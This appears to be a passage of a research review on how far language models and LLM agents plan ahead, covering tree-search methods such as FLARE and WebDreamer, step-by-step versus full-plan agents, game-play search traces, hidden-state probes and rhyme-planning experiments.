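The small Llama model with FLARE beat GPT-4o with the single-step rule in five of six comparisons and trailed it in the sixth, 58.1% to 58.2%. On CWQ, changing the framework helped the small Llama model more than adding FLARE did. Moving from Think-on-Graph to Plan-on-Graph with the single-step rule raised its accuracy from 46.9% to 65.8%, while adding FLARE within Think-on-Graph raised it to 58.1%.

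Search uses many tokens. Wang and colleagues report that the single-step rule uses the fewest but gains almost nothing from a larger budget. Beam search and lookahead improve at first and then level off, while FLARE keeps improving as it uses more tokens. In their ablations, which removed one component at a time, the full system averaged 74.9% accuracy with about 21,000 tokens. The accuracies in these ablations match those of the small Llama model in Think-on-Graph.

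Without the limit on proposed links, accuracy at 15,000 tokens fell to 69.5%, a drop equal to about half of FLARE's advantage over the single-step rule for this model. Recovering the lost accuracy without the limit took 61,000 tokens. The limit restricts the agent to links the model has proposed, although Wang and colleagues say it does not influence the agent's preferences. Much of the benefit at a normal budget therefore depends on the model's first judgment about which links to consider.

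Removing the memory of scored paths hardly changed accuracy (74.6%) but increased token use to 34,000. With the budget held near its original level, accuracy without the memory was 72.7%.

The researchers also read 50 failed runs for each rule and question set. Early wrong turns were the main cause of failure for the single-step rule and beam search. FLARE's failures more often involved going in circles or stopping too soon. This compares shares of each rule's failures, so loops can make up a larger share of FLARE's failures even if FLARE loops no more often than the others.

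### Foresight or better scoring

The experiment was meant to hold the evaluation signal fixed, and it does for the first three rules, which all use step scores. FLARE's language model instead compares whole paths side by side. FLARE also runs more simulations, looks one step further ahead and backs up values, so its lead over simple lookahead has several possible causes.

The comparison between the single-step and lookahead rules is cleaner because both use the same kind of score. Lookahead gained 6.7 points on CWQ, 6.5 on WebQSP and 5.1 on GrailQA, roughly half of FLARE's total gain on each. This is the paper's best evidence that looking one step further ahead helps. The other half could come from any of FLARE's additional features.

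FLARE's gains probably come partly from better evaluation of the options, not only from foresight. If foresight were the main cause, FLARE should help most when the answer is far away. But it gained about as much on WebQSP, where one or two hops are enough (11.7 points), as on CWQ, where questions can need more (12.0 points). It also removed 54% of the single-step rule's errors on WebQSP and only 30% on CWQ. This evidence is only suggestive, because the question sets differ in more than length.

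A direct test would have the model compare the eight links side by side, with the same token budget but no simulated steps. Another would use simulated paths that carry no useful information, as a placebo control. The ablations include neither test. They examine two features that reduce FLARE's computation, and leave both the simulated steps and the comparative scoring in place.

### A trained policy that does as well

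Wang and colleagues then tested their planner with GPT-4o mini on 200 tasks from ALFWorld, the household game. They compared it with ReAct, Reflexion (which adds written reflection on earlier attempts), and a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

| Agent | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|
| ReAct | 61.3 |
| Reflexion | 64.2 |
| ReAct with beam search | 66.7 |
| ReAct with Monte Carlo tree search | 73.5 |
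| Trained policy that writes thoughts | 77.4 |
| ReAct with FLARE | 77.8 |

FLARE beats plain ReAct by 16.5 points, or about 33 tasks in 200, but it beats the trained policy by less than one task. If two methods were tested on independent samples of this size, chance alone could easily produce a gap of 8 points between them. FLARE's 4.3-point lead over ordinary tree search is also within that range. FLARE differs from ordinary tree search mainly by replanning after every action, so this lead is weak evidence that replanning helps.

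The near tie weakens the paper's broader claim that coherent behavior over many steps requires explicit planning when the agent acts, because the trained policy completed as many tasks, within the margin of error, without outside search. Wang and colleagues credit the policy with "partial" lookahead and value backup, and its thoughts could contain some lookahead. Training may instead have shaped its action scores to reflect later rewards, so that it could choose well without simulating anything. Success rates can't distinguish between these explanations. Under either one, an agent can perform this well without a search program, and under the second, it may not need lookahead when it chooses an action.

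Other trained policies have scored well above this level. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) reports 77.6% on ALFWorld for GRPO, which samples several attempts at a task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The paper's own method, which also compares actions taken from the same state, reached 90.8%. In *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026), a policy with 1.5 billion parameters completed 93.65% of tasks, and one with 7 billion completed 96.30%.

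These figures show that a policy can reach FLARE's 77.8% without explicit search. They don't show that training is better than search in general, because the models and test procedures differ from those of Wang and colleagues, and the policies were trained in ALFWorld before the test. FLARE needs no such training, but it has to run simulations at every step and needs something to simulate with. A trained policy requires most of its computation in advance, and may need new training for a different kind of task.

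### Newer models on a larger graph

All four language models in the knowledge-graph experiments date from 2024, and two are small. The agents also had two advantages that an agent searching the open web does not have, because each graph was sure to contain the answer and the simulations used the graph's true links.

*LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (Ziomek, Bankes and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a game in which they travel from one Wikipedia page to another by choosing one link at a time. The graph has 549,232 pages, and a path to the target always exists. The model has 30 steps to reach it. At each step, the model sees the titles of up to 50 links and the pages it has already visited, but it can't check what lies beyond a link before following it.

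| Games won (%) | 3–4 links apart | 5–6 links apart | 7–8 links apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 84.5 | 39.3 | 7.0 |
| GPT-5 | 92.5 | 60.0 | 15.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.0 | 56.7 | 16.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 96.0 | 69.8 | 29.0 |

Newer models won more games, but all of them did much worse over longer distances. Ziomek and colleagues read 18 games each by Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 and found that both often thought ahead, speculating about later pages and sketching plans of several steps. A common plan was to head first for a broad page with many links. The models had more trouble changing a plan that wasn't working. Gemini 3 revisited a page in 86% of the hardest games and won only 10% of those, but it won all the others. Part of this difference arises because a losing game lasts the full 30 steps, which gives the model more chances to revisit a page.

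The researchers also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with a reward for picking the link closest to the target, which amounts to training it on the action value itself. After 300 training steps, it won 67.5% of easy games, up from 22.5%, but only 4.6% of medium games, up from 1.3%, and still no hard ones. Its training examples were at most six links from the target, so it had not learned to score links well at greater distances.

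Strong models from early 2026 still had difficulty with the benchmark's long walks when they chose one link at a time. The benchmark includes no version with added search, so it does not show whether FLARE would have helped them.

### Writing the whole plan in advance

An agent can also write out every step before it starts, instead of choosing one step at a time. Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, compared the two approaches on questions that require several calls to a database or a search tool. In the full-plan condition, the model wrote the complete sequence of calls, a program carried them out, and the model planned again only if a call failed. In the step-by-step condition, the model saw each result before writing the next call.

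The two conditions used the same tools and worked examples, and nearly identical prompts. Both allowed up to 30 tool calls, with up to eight retries after failures. The researchers used about 3,000 questions from five sources, including WebQSP and GrailQA, and ran each configuration three times. In the main tests, the tools tolerated small mistakes, such as a slightly wrong name for a database field. The accuracies below are simple averages over the five sources.

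| Model | Accuracy, full plan (%) | Accuracy, step by step (%) | Input tokens, step by step relative to full plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 67.7 | 68.1 | 1.4 to 3.2 times |
| GPT-5 mini | 75.7 | 75.0 | 1.8 to 4.6 times |
| Qwen3 235B | 69.5 | 71.6 | 1.3 to 3.7 times |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.2 | 69.1 | 1.9 to 4.7 times |

The two approaches were within four percentage points of each other in 17 of the 20 pairings of a model with a question source. The full plan did better in two of the remaining pairings, by 15.4 and 17.2 points, both with Gemini 3 Flash. Step-by-step choice did better by 9.8 points in the last one, Qwen3 on questions that required searching Wikipedia.

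Step-by-step choice cost more mainly because the model had to reread the instructions, tool descriptions and history before every call. The output itself was shorter than with a full plan for every model except GPT-5 mini, which wrote 1.4 to 2.2 times as much.

Otani and colleagues tested whether agents that choose one step at a time fall further behind as the chain of dependent calls grows longer, as would be expected if choosing this way made them short-sighted. They used a regression that accounted for each question's structure. Longer chains lowered accuracy under both approaches, but in ten of twelve analyses they did not lower it significantly more for step-by-step choice.

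Gemini's losses seem to have a different cause. After a failed call, it often repeated the call word for word. On GrailQA, it did this at least once in 29.3% of questions when working step by step, compared with 1.9% with full plans. In one example, it repeated a search for the director John Schlesinger's occupations after the first attempt returned an error. With a full plan, it reworded the search after each failure and moved on to other parts of the question. Otani and colleagues suggest that having to rewrite the rest of the plan pushes the model to reconsider its strategy. GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen3 rarely repeated calls under either approach.

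Less forgiving tools did not give step-by-step choice a general advantage over full plans, even though choosing step by step gave the agent feedback sooner. In most cases, scores fell by similar amounts under both approaches. But when the Wikipedia search returned only its top result, Gemini lost 19.0 points step by step and 6.5 with full plans, while GPT-5 mini gained 1.4 points step by step and lost 6.7 with full plans.

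These results contradict Wang and colleagues less directly than one might expect from the shared question sets. Wang and colleagues' single-step rule picks the link with the highest local score. Otani's step-by-step agent reads the whole question and writes its next call freely, so its choice may already take later calls into account. Otani's full-plan agent writes one plan without simulating or comparing alternatives. Otani's experiment therefore tests how long an agent should commit to a plan, and provides little evidence about the value of tree search.

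It does suggest when step-by-step choice is harmless. A question such as "Which company has more employees, Google or the parent company of Instagram?" nearly determines the calls the agent needs. A wrong query wastes tokens but leaves the database unchanged, so the agent can try another. In the trap experiments, by contrast, an attractive first step could make the answer unreachable.

Choosing one step at a time can even be safer when the agent lacks facts that a plan would need. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a maze with hidden connections between rooms and in a simplified version of ALFWorld. Cautious agents planned only as far as the facts they had observed allowed. Bold agents guessed the missing facts, planned all the way to the goal and replanned when an action failed. The two types of agent solved similar shares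 of the tasks.

In the maze, the cautious agents attempted far fewer impossible actions than the bold agents. The bold agents saved few model calls when they had to guess which rooms were connected. When Huang and colleagues told the bold agents which rooms were usually connected, those agents needed about 40% fewer calls than the cautious agents, who never received this information. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the benefit of the information from the benefit of planning further ahead. The information was also unusually reliable, because the researchers calculated it from the test mazes.

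They recommend cautious planning where a failed action has serious or permanent consequences, as in a laboratory procedure, and bold planning where hints are reliable and mistakes are easy to undo. In the maze, an agent that began with full plans and became cautious after a set number of failures made fewer failed attempts than the bold agent, with nearly as few model calls.

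## How far ahead models look in their reasoning and hidden states

Success rates could not show whether the trained policy in ALFWorld looked ahead or had only learned good scores. Other researchers have examined how models reach a choice by studying the reasoning they write and their hidden states, the lists of numbers that the network computes at every token. In a board game and a range of reasoning tasks, most of the evidence suggests that models look only a short way ahead, though some of it is weaker than it first appears. In rhyming poems, however, models clearly prepare for a word they have not yet written.

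### Search trees from a board game

In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had 27 language models play four-in-a-row against each other. Players take turns placing a piece on any empty square of a four-by-nine board, and the first to line up four pieces wins. The game is probably rarer online than chess, so a model is less likely to have memorized good moves. Each pair of models played four games, 1,404 in total.

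The companies behind GPT-5, Claude and similar models release only summaries of the models' reasoning. The analysis therefore covers 9,696 traces from the 14 models whose full reasoning was available, including DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2-Thinking.

GPT-5 turned each trace into a search tree. For example, if a model wrote that it could play on one square and the opponent might answer on either of two others, the tree had one candidate move with two replies. Depth is measured in plies, or single moves by one player, so the candidate is at depth 1 and the replies are at depth 2.

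Extraction errors could make models look short-sighted by dropping their deeper moves. To check, an annotator converted 140 traces into trees by hand. GPT-5's trees had the same maximum depth as the annotator's in 98.6% of traces and matched them exactly in 75%. GPT-5 missed more of the deep moves than the shallow ones, but it also added some that the annotator had not marked, so the totals at each depth were close.

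The traces were shallow, with an average maximum depth of 1.78 plies across models, from 1.00 for the shallowest to 3.48 for the deepest. Models that built larger trees won more games. GPT-OSS-120B built larger trees and won more games at high reasoning effort than at medium. Extra effort may also help in other ways, such as reading the board correctly.

In a regression of win rate on search breadth and depth across 14 models, breadth (the number of first moves a model considered) predicted win rate, but depth did not (p = 0.82). This is only weak evidence that depth doesn't help, because models that searched more broadly also tended to search more deeply, and the regression can't separate the two effects well with so few models.

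### Four rules for predicting the move

Chen and colleagues tested how well the written lookahead explained the moves. They compared four rules for predicting a model's move, all of which use the same formula, h(s), to score a board s. The formula rewards pieces near the center and counts each player's unblocked lines of two, three or four. They fitted its weights to each model's own moves.

| Rule | What it scores |
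|---|---|
| No tree | The board after every legal move, whatever the trace contains |
| Myopic | The board after each candidate move in the trace |
| Full tree | The last board in each written line of play, passed back on the assumption that both sides choose their best moves |
| Discount | A mixture of each board's own score and the value of what follows |

The discount rule gives a board the value

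V(s) = (1 − γ) h(s) + γ · best V(s′),

where s′ stands for the boards that the trace considers next. The best value is the highest when the model is to move and the lowest when the opponent is. A board with no written continuation is worth h(s). At γ = 1 this is the full-tree rule, and at γ = 0 it is the myopic rule. A fitted γ near zero therefore means that the moves written after a candidate add almost nothing to the prediction.

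Suppose move A leads to a board worth 2, but the trace includes a reply that lowers its value to −5. Move B leads to a board worth 1, and the trace includes a reply that lowers its value to 0. The myopic rule picks A and the full-tree rule picks B. The discount rule scores A at 2 − 7γ and B at 1 − γ, so it switches to B once γ exceeds about 0.17.

The myopic rule predicted moves better than the full-tree rule for all 13 models with enough usable traces. When only one of the two rules was right, the myopic rule was right on 1,236 turns and the full-tree rule on 512. The fitted γ was near zero for every model. Knowing which candidate moves were in a model's tree still improved the predictions, most of all for models that considered only a few.

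The result partly depends on the scoring formula. Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis with a more general formula that counts every mixture of pieces in a line of four. The myopic rule still fitted better than the full-tree rule for every model, and γ was 0 for 10 of the 13. But γ rose to 0.21 for GPT-OSS-120B at high effort, 0.23 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking and 0.44 for GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort. Chen and colleagues call these values small, yet any of them would change the choice from A to B in the example above, so these models may have made some use of their deeper moves.

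A model following the myopic rule can still avoid an immediate loss, because the formula counts the opponent's threats. A board where the opponent has three in a row and an open fourth square scores badly even if the model simulates no reply. Models that gave more weight to the opponent's threats relative to their own won more games.

The full-tree rule may also be a poor description of sensible lookahead. A trace often follows one candidate move for several turns and mentions another only in passing, so the rule compares boards at different depths. When the trace includes the opponent's reply, the board gains an opposing piece, which can lower the score of the move the model examined most closely. To test whether their method could tell the two rules apart, Chen and colleagues generated artificial moves from each and checked which rule fitted better. The method succeeded for 12 of the 13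 models, but this test can't show whether the models used their lookahead in a way that neither rule describes.

### People playing the same game

The comparison with people comes from *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, by van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues. They fitted a search program to the players' moves to infer how far ahead each person planned. Their estimates fell between 4 and 6 plies and rose with experience.

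Those figures are not directly comparable with 1.78. For people, depth is the length of the best line of play in a fitted program's tree, while for language models it is the number of successive moves in the text. Van Opheusden and colleagues caution that their program plans the later moves only loosely. It also often keeps searching after its decision has settled, and a version that stops earlier gives lower depth estimates. Players' accounts also suggested shallower planning. People may well look further ahead than these models, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

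Chen and colleagues also say that human expertise comes mainly from deeper search, but the human data are more mixed. Over five sessions, 30 players gained an average of 90 Elo points, of which van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 to deeper planning and 46 to fewer lapses of attention. In a separate experiment, longer time limits increased planning depth without improving play. A rule with tree search still predicted people's moves better than one without it, which is the reverse of the result for language models.

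### Deleting parts of the reasoning

A good statistical fit does not show which parts of a trace caused the move. To test this, Chen and colleagues deleted paragraphs from the traces of three models, gave each model the edited text as its own reasoning, and had it choose a move without thinking further. Claude Opus 4.7 had labeled each paragraph by its role and by the moves simulated in it. The researchers always removed the final decision so that the model could not copy it.

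| Edit, in addition to removing the final decision | Moves changed in the three models (%) |
|---|---|
| Remove the largest branch for a move not chosen | 1.2, 0.0, 0.4 |
| Remove the whole branch for the chosen move | 32.0, 38.8, 60.2 |
| Remove that branch, then restore its depth-1 paragraphs | 4.1, 2.5, 4.5 |
| Restore deeper paragraphs as well | 3.7, 2.1, 2.4 |

Removing only the final decision changed at most 2.1% of moves. Removing the analysis of the chosen move had a clear effect, and restoring its depth-1 paragraphs reversed most of it. Restoring the deeper paragraphs reduced the changes by at most another 2.1 percentage points. Chen and colleagues conclude that the shallowest evaluation of each move drives the choice.

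The test supports a narrower conclusion, because deleting the lookahead may leave its result in the text. A depth-1 paragraph mentions only the model's own possible first moves, but the model may have written it after working through the opponent's replies, and it can include the judgment that a move looks strong. If lookahead produced that judgment, deleting the lookahead afterward would change little. A stronger test would alter the deeper moves before the model judges the move, then let it continue reasoning.

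The deeper paragraphs in the last row are also limited to those that mention only the opponent's replies, according to the paper's appendix. Passages that follow a line of play through both sides' moves, which probably contain much of the lookahead, are deleted in both conditions. The models could evidently repeat their choice without those passages, but they may have needed them to make it the first time.

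### Why written lookahead might go unused

If the models really do ignore their deeper moves, Chen and colleagues suggest that the Transformer's attention mechanism, which retrieves information from earlier text, may fail to keep track of a tree or pass values back through it. This can't be a general limit of the architecture, because the chess model of Schultz and colleagues did act on the search trees it wrote out. Another possible reason is that ordinary training for reasoning doesn't teach this skill.

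The models may instead have learned to respond to obvious threats without comparing where different sequences of moves end. This would fit the finding that models won more often when they gave more weight to the opponent's threats.

Ignoring deep predictions could be sensible. If a model often gets the board position wrong after a few imagined moves, acting on those predictions could make its play worse, as the theory of planning with inaccurate models suggests. Chen and colleagues do not measure how accurate the deeper predictions were, so it is hard to know whether training models to rely on them would help.

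All this evidence comes from one game and models with open traces. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 played in the tournament, but the summaries of their reasoning leave out too much to show whether they used deep lookahead. Models may reason differently on other tasks. *ReJump*, which turns reasoning traces into trees of problem-solving steps, found that models with similar accuracy on two tasks could reason quite differently.

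### Keeping track of a search

In *LinTree*, Kang, Teh and Lee (2026) tested whether a model benefits from seeing its whole search history. They trained Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, to write out searches for three kinds of puzzle: rearranging stacks of blocks (Blocks World), crossing a grid with obstacles (Navigation), and pushing boxes onto targets (Sokoban). The model first learned to imitate recorded searches. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for correct solutions and short searches.

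In the ordinary format, each line of the search gives an action and the resulting state. When the search backtracks to an earlier state, the text does not identify that state. The LinTree format numbers every state and gives each step a parent pointer, which is the number of the state it starts from.

Kang and colleagues compared both versions with an outside search program that used the same small language model to score possible steps, but showed it only the current state and the goal.

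| Puzzles solved (%) | Blocks World | Navigation | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history, no parent pointers | 97.3 | 94.9 | 85.9 |
| Whole history, with parent pointers | 100.0 | 100.0 | 89.6 |
| Outside search, current state only | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.1 |

Without pointers, the model solved fewer puzzles than the outside program in all three domains, although it explored slightly fewer states. With pointers, it solved more puzzles and searched more efficiently. In Sokoban, for example, the average number of steps explored fell from 63.5 to 52.8.

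The outside program's one advantage was that it always calculated the result of an action correctly. When Kang and colleagues blocked illegal actions in the version with pointers, that version's success rate in Sokoban rose to 98.9%, close to the program's.

Without pointers, the model often failed by writing down a wrong plan even though the states in its trace already contained a path to the goal. This happened in 74% of failures in Blocks World, 94% in Navigation and 71% in Sokoban. With pointers, the model had no failures in Blocks World or Navigation, and the share in Sokoban fell to 45%.

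This resembles the gap Chen and colleagues describe between writing out lookahead and using it. A small change in notation helped, which also supports their suggestion that models lose track of the tree. It is unclear how far the result applies to a large reasoning model that writes ordinary prose.

### Reading later steps from hidden states

A model's hidden states might encode where its reasoning is going even when its text doesn't show it. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for this information using a method they call Tele-Lens. The method trains a small network, called a probe, to make predictions from the hidden state at one token. The probe compresses the hidden state to 256 numbers and expands it again. To predict words and answers, it then passes the result through the model's own output layer.

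Xu and colleagues trained separate probes to predict the next eight tokens, the total length of the reasoning, and the final answer. They used 12 tasks, from artificial puzzles to mathematics, logic and general knowledge. They studied Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained on these tasks to reason more briefly and directly. They treat the smaller model as an upper bound on foresight.

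In the Parity puzzle, models decide whether a certain digit appears an even or odd number of times in a sequence. Both models counted through the digits in their reasoning. Just before they counted the last digit, the probes gave the correct answer a probability of 0.51, about chance. Just after, the probability was 0.97 for the specially trained model and 0.94 for Qwen3-32B. In a puzzle about whether two points lie on the same loop, the probes could likewise read the answer only once the model had traced a complete path or loop.

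On questions about common sense and general knowledge, by contrast, the probes could often predict the answer from the first few tokens of reasoning. On almost all tasks, though, these early predictions were less accurate than the answers the model gave without reasoning. Xu and colleagues interpret the early signal as a rough impression of the answer. When Qwen3-32B was set to skip reasoning if the signal was confident, it did so on 16.2% of the common-sense questions and none of the Parity ones, and average accuracy across all the tasks fell by only 0.03 percentage points.

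The probes could also predict the wording only a short way ahead. For the specially trained model, the probe's top five guesses included the correct token more than half the time for the next two tokens, and accuracy generally declined after that. The probes could predict further ahead on Parity and the loop puzzle, where the reasoning follows a fixed pattern. They could seldom predict the length of the reasoning, except in tasks where it depends mainly on the length of the question.

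These results show that the models did not work out precise answers far in advance, but they are weaker evidence about planning. A person can plan to count a jar of coins without knowing the total. Similarly, a model that starts a Parity problem by counting digits may have a plan without knowing the answer, especially since both models answered almost at random when they couldn't write out the count. The probes do not test whether a model has compared the consequences of different actions, which an agent needs to do. They can also miss information that the network stores in a form they can't decode.

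### Rhymes chosen before the line

The clearest evidence of foresight inside the network comes from a poetry experiment. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model's second line ended in "a starving rabbit". Anthropic, which makes Claude and employs most of the researchers, reports that they had expected the model to write word by word without much forethought.

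Lindsey and colleagues traced the computation by training a replacement for part of the network. The replacement breaks that part's activity into features, many of which respond to one recognizable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break before the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the line often ended in "habit" instead, and the words leading up to it changed as well. When they added features for "rabbit" or "green" in a sample of 25 poems, the line ended with the added word 70% of the time.

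Changing the hidden state in these experiments changed the text, which shows that the planned word affected the writing. A probe alone can't show this. The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model hadn't planned the rest or because their method missed the planning.

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) found similar effects in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They measured the average difference between hidden states for lines with one rhyme and lines with another, then added this difference at a single token near the end of the first line. This usually changed the rhyme of the next line and often the words before it. For example, one model had written a line that began "Soaring above" and ended in "sing". With the change, the line began the same way but went on to "a golden light".

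Maar and colleagues also removed the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then asked the model to fill in the missing word. Even without the first line, it chose the original rhyme more often than chance, so the remaining words of the second line evidently made that rhyme more likely.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, use a stricter definition of planning, under which a model must have an internal representation of a later word that both causes that word and shapes the words before it. One of their tasks was to complete the phrase "Someone who handles financial records is". A model planning to write "accountant" should first write "an". Among five Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, only the largest did this reliably, and the two smallest always wrote "a". Switching off the features for the planned word made the models less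 likely to write "an" where it was needed.

Hanna and Ameisen found that when Qwen3 models wrote rhyming couplets, they often identified a rhyme in advance, but it seldom affected the rest of the line. This seems to conflict with the results of Maar and colleagues, who also tested Qwen3 models. The results probably differ partly because Maar and colleagues measured whether the wording made a rhyme more likely, while Hanna and Ameisen looked for specific features that caused the earlier words.

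Model size matters for at least some of these abilities. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) compared how well probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break and at the first token after it. Probes did better at the line break, and the gap grew from 0.11 in the smallest Gemma 3 model (1 billion parameters) to 0.38 in the largest (27 billion).

### Preparation or by-product

A hidden state can contain information about later words even if the model did not store it for later use. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two explanations for this information. In pre-caching, the network computes something at one token that is useful only at later ones. In breadcrumbs, whatever helps to predict the next token also happens to help later.

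Ordinary training adjusts the computation at each token to reduce errors at later tokens as well, which encourages pre-caching, or preparing hidden states for later use. Wu and colleagues removed this part of the training signal to produce what they call myopic models. These models can still read earlier hidden states, but they are not trained to prepare those states for later use.

On an artificial task that required advance preparation, normally trained models did well, while myopic ones did little better than always answering zero. On ordinary text, the difference was small. A normally trained GPT-2 had a prediction error (cross-entropy loss) of 3.28, compared with 3.40 for the myopic version and 5.33 for a version that couldn't use earlier hidden states. The myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of context, which suggests that breadcrumbs explain most of that benefit. Pre-caching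 became more important in larger models, but the largest model Wu and colleagues tested had only 2.8 billion parameters.

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) supports the breadcrumbs explanation in Gemma 2. Features that the model had learned through pre-caching contributed less to predicting tokens up to five places ahead than features it had learned for immediate prediction.

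The horizon also depends on the training data. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that models trained on text from an artificial grammar mainly held information about the next few tokens, while models trained to find paths held much more about later ones. A short horizon on one kind of text is therefore weak evidence of a short horizon on another, even within the same type of network.

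### Why planning a sentence differs from planning actions

A model that plans a rhyme writes every word leading up to it, so it doesn't have to predict how an environment or an opponent will respond. It can pick a familiar rhyme and write toward it, and if one phrase doesn't fit, another usually will. Maar and colleagues note that a model can do this well enough with only limited planning.

In four-in-a-row, a promising move may fail because of the opponent's reply. The model has to predict that reply, evaluate the resulting board and use that evaluation to re-evaluate the first move. The rhyme experiments don't require this last step. A household agent has no opponent, but it still has to predict the effects of its actions, and it may not be able to undo them.

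The two cases also differ in training. Poems contain both the rhyme and the words that lead up to it, so a model can learn the connection from text alone. The consequences of an action come from the environment, so a model can learn from them only if its training includes them. Even when the text contains the whole answer, a model can fail to learn the first step, as Bachmann and Nagarajan showed with star-shaped graphs.

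The rhyme results contradict the claim that writing one token at a time is inherently short-sighted, because a model can represent a goal in its hidden state and choose earlier words to suit it. An agent could in principle choose its actions the same way, to suit a goal such as "wash the mug before putting it away". Researchers could test this by changing the hidden representation of a later subgoal in a game like ALFWorld and checking whether the agent's earlier actions change too.

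## Tree search and simulated outcomes in working agents

A program that calls the model repeatedly can add lookahead whether or not the model plans ahead in its own text or hidden states. Such programs have raised success rates on web tasks, in household games and on mathematics problems, sometimes doubling them. They use about two to fifty times as much computation as an agent that acts immediately. Few experiments give the simpler agent the same amount of computation, but in some that do, having the model write several complete answers and keeping the one with the best score works as well as searching.

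### What the methods search

Most current methods build on three designs from 2023. *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, a review by Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes one of them, Tree of Thoughts, as a search over reasoning. The language model proposes several next steps and rates them, and the program continues from the best few. The method doesn't need to predict how the world will respond, because each step only adds text to the reasoning.

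RAP (Reasoning via Planning) also has the language model predict the state that each step leads to, and runs Monte Carlo tree search over these predictions. LATS (Language Agent Tree Search) applies the same kind of search to an agent's real actions, so the agent must be able to return to an earlier state and try something else. *Non-Myopic Generation of Language Models for Reasoning and Planning* (Ma, Zhao et al., 2025) leaves LATS out of its comparisons because LATS mainly suits tasks in which the agent doesn't change its environment, such as answering questions.

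| Method | What it searches | What predicts outcomes | What scores them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree of Thoughts | Steps of reasoning | Nothing | The language model |
| RAP | Steps of reasoning or actions | The language model | The language model |
| LATS | Real actions | The environment itself | The language model and task feedback |
| WebDreamer | Possible actions on a web page | The language model | The language model |
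| Predictive-Decoding | Sampled continuations | The language model | The model's own probabilities, or a separate scorer |
| LWM-Planner | Actions, a few steps deep | The language model, given learned facts | The language model, given learned facts |

### Simulating a click before making it

An agent on the live web often can't undo actions such as submitting an order, creating an account or changing a privacy setting. An earlier tree-search agent returned to a previous page by resetting a private copy of the website and repeating its clicks, but an agent can't reset a real shop's website. In *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) instead had a language model predict the result of each action.

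The program WebDreamer first samples several candidate actions and asks the model to discard irrelevant ones. For each remaining action, the model writes a short description of how the page would change. It then rates the outcome as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0), and the program averages the ratings over several simulations. In one example, an agent looking for a disk could click "Office Products", click "Electronics" or type into the search box. "Electronics" received the highest average, 0.8, so the agent clicked it, looked at the real page and repeated the process from there.

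Gu and colleagues compared this with a reactive agent, which acts on the current page without simulating anything. Both used GPT-4o.

| Tasks completed (%) | VisualWebArena | Online-Mind2Web | Mind2Web-Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive agent | 17.6 | 26.0 | 20.2 |
| WebDreamer | 23.6 | 37.0 | 25.0 |
| Tree search with resets | 26.2 | not possible | not possible |

VisualWebArena runs on private copies of websites, while the other two benchmarks use real ones. The gain is largest on Online-Mind2Web, but it comes from a sample of 100 tasks. Chance could produce a gap of up to about 13 points between two independent samples of that size. The comparison here is somewhat more precise because both agents attempted the same tasks. An automatic judge decided which attempts succeeded, and its verdicts match human ones about 85% of the time. On Mind2Web-Live, the gain is five tasks out of 104.

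On VisualWebArena, WebDreamer took two to three times as long per task as the reactive agent, and tree search took nine to twelve times as long. Gu and colleagues didn't give the reactive agent extra time, for example by letting it sample several actions and vote. They did test a version that rated the candidate actions without simulating them, but this improved results only slightly.

In all these results, WebDreamer simulated a single action. Extending the simulation to two or three actions on Online-Mind2Web lowered the success rate, though it stayed above the reactive agent's. The model tended to simulate helpful next actions that the predicted page didn't offer. Every path then seemed to be going well, so the scores no longer separated a good first click from a bad one. Theory predicts this problem for deep search with a poor simulator.

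Simulation also makes irreversible actions only somewhat safer, because the model can fail to predict their effects. For example, if it doesn't predict that clicking a button places an order, the agent finds out only after the order is placed.

### Weighting the next step by sampled futures

Predictive-Decoding, the method of Ma and colleagues, doesn't build a tree. Before each step, the language model samples K possible continuations, each several steps long. The program gives more weight to those the model considers more probable, draws one at random according to these weights, and carries out only its first step. Then it samples again from the new state. The resulting probability of choosing action a is proportional to

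P(a | past) × exp( E[P(a, future | past)] / τ ).

The first factor is the model's ordinary probability for the action. The second contains the average probability of the action together with the futures sampled after it. A lower temperature τ gives those futures more weight. If one sampled continuation has a probability of 0.6 and another 0.5, the program picks the first about 52% of the time at τ = 1, 73% at τ = 0.1, and almost always at τ = 0.01.

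The formula rewards continuations that the model finds likely, which may differ from those that reach the goal. The same problem affects the paper's evidence that language models are short-sighted. Ma and colleagues compared the probability of an answer written in the usual way with that of the most probable answer they could find, and counted the answer as myopic if the difference exceeded 0.01. Llama 3 8B was myopic on 62.8% of problems from GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems, and on 59.1% from MATH, which is harder. Wrong answers were myopic more often than right ones (76.5% against 57.3% on GSM8K). But because more than half of the right answers were also myopic, the measure mostly shows that step-by-step writing misses the model's most probable text, not how often that harms the plan.

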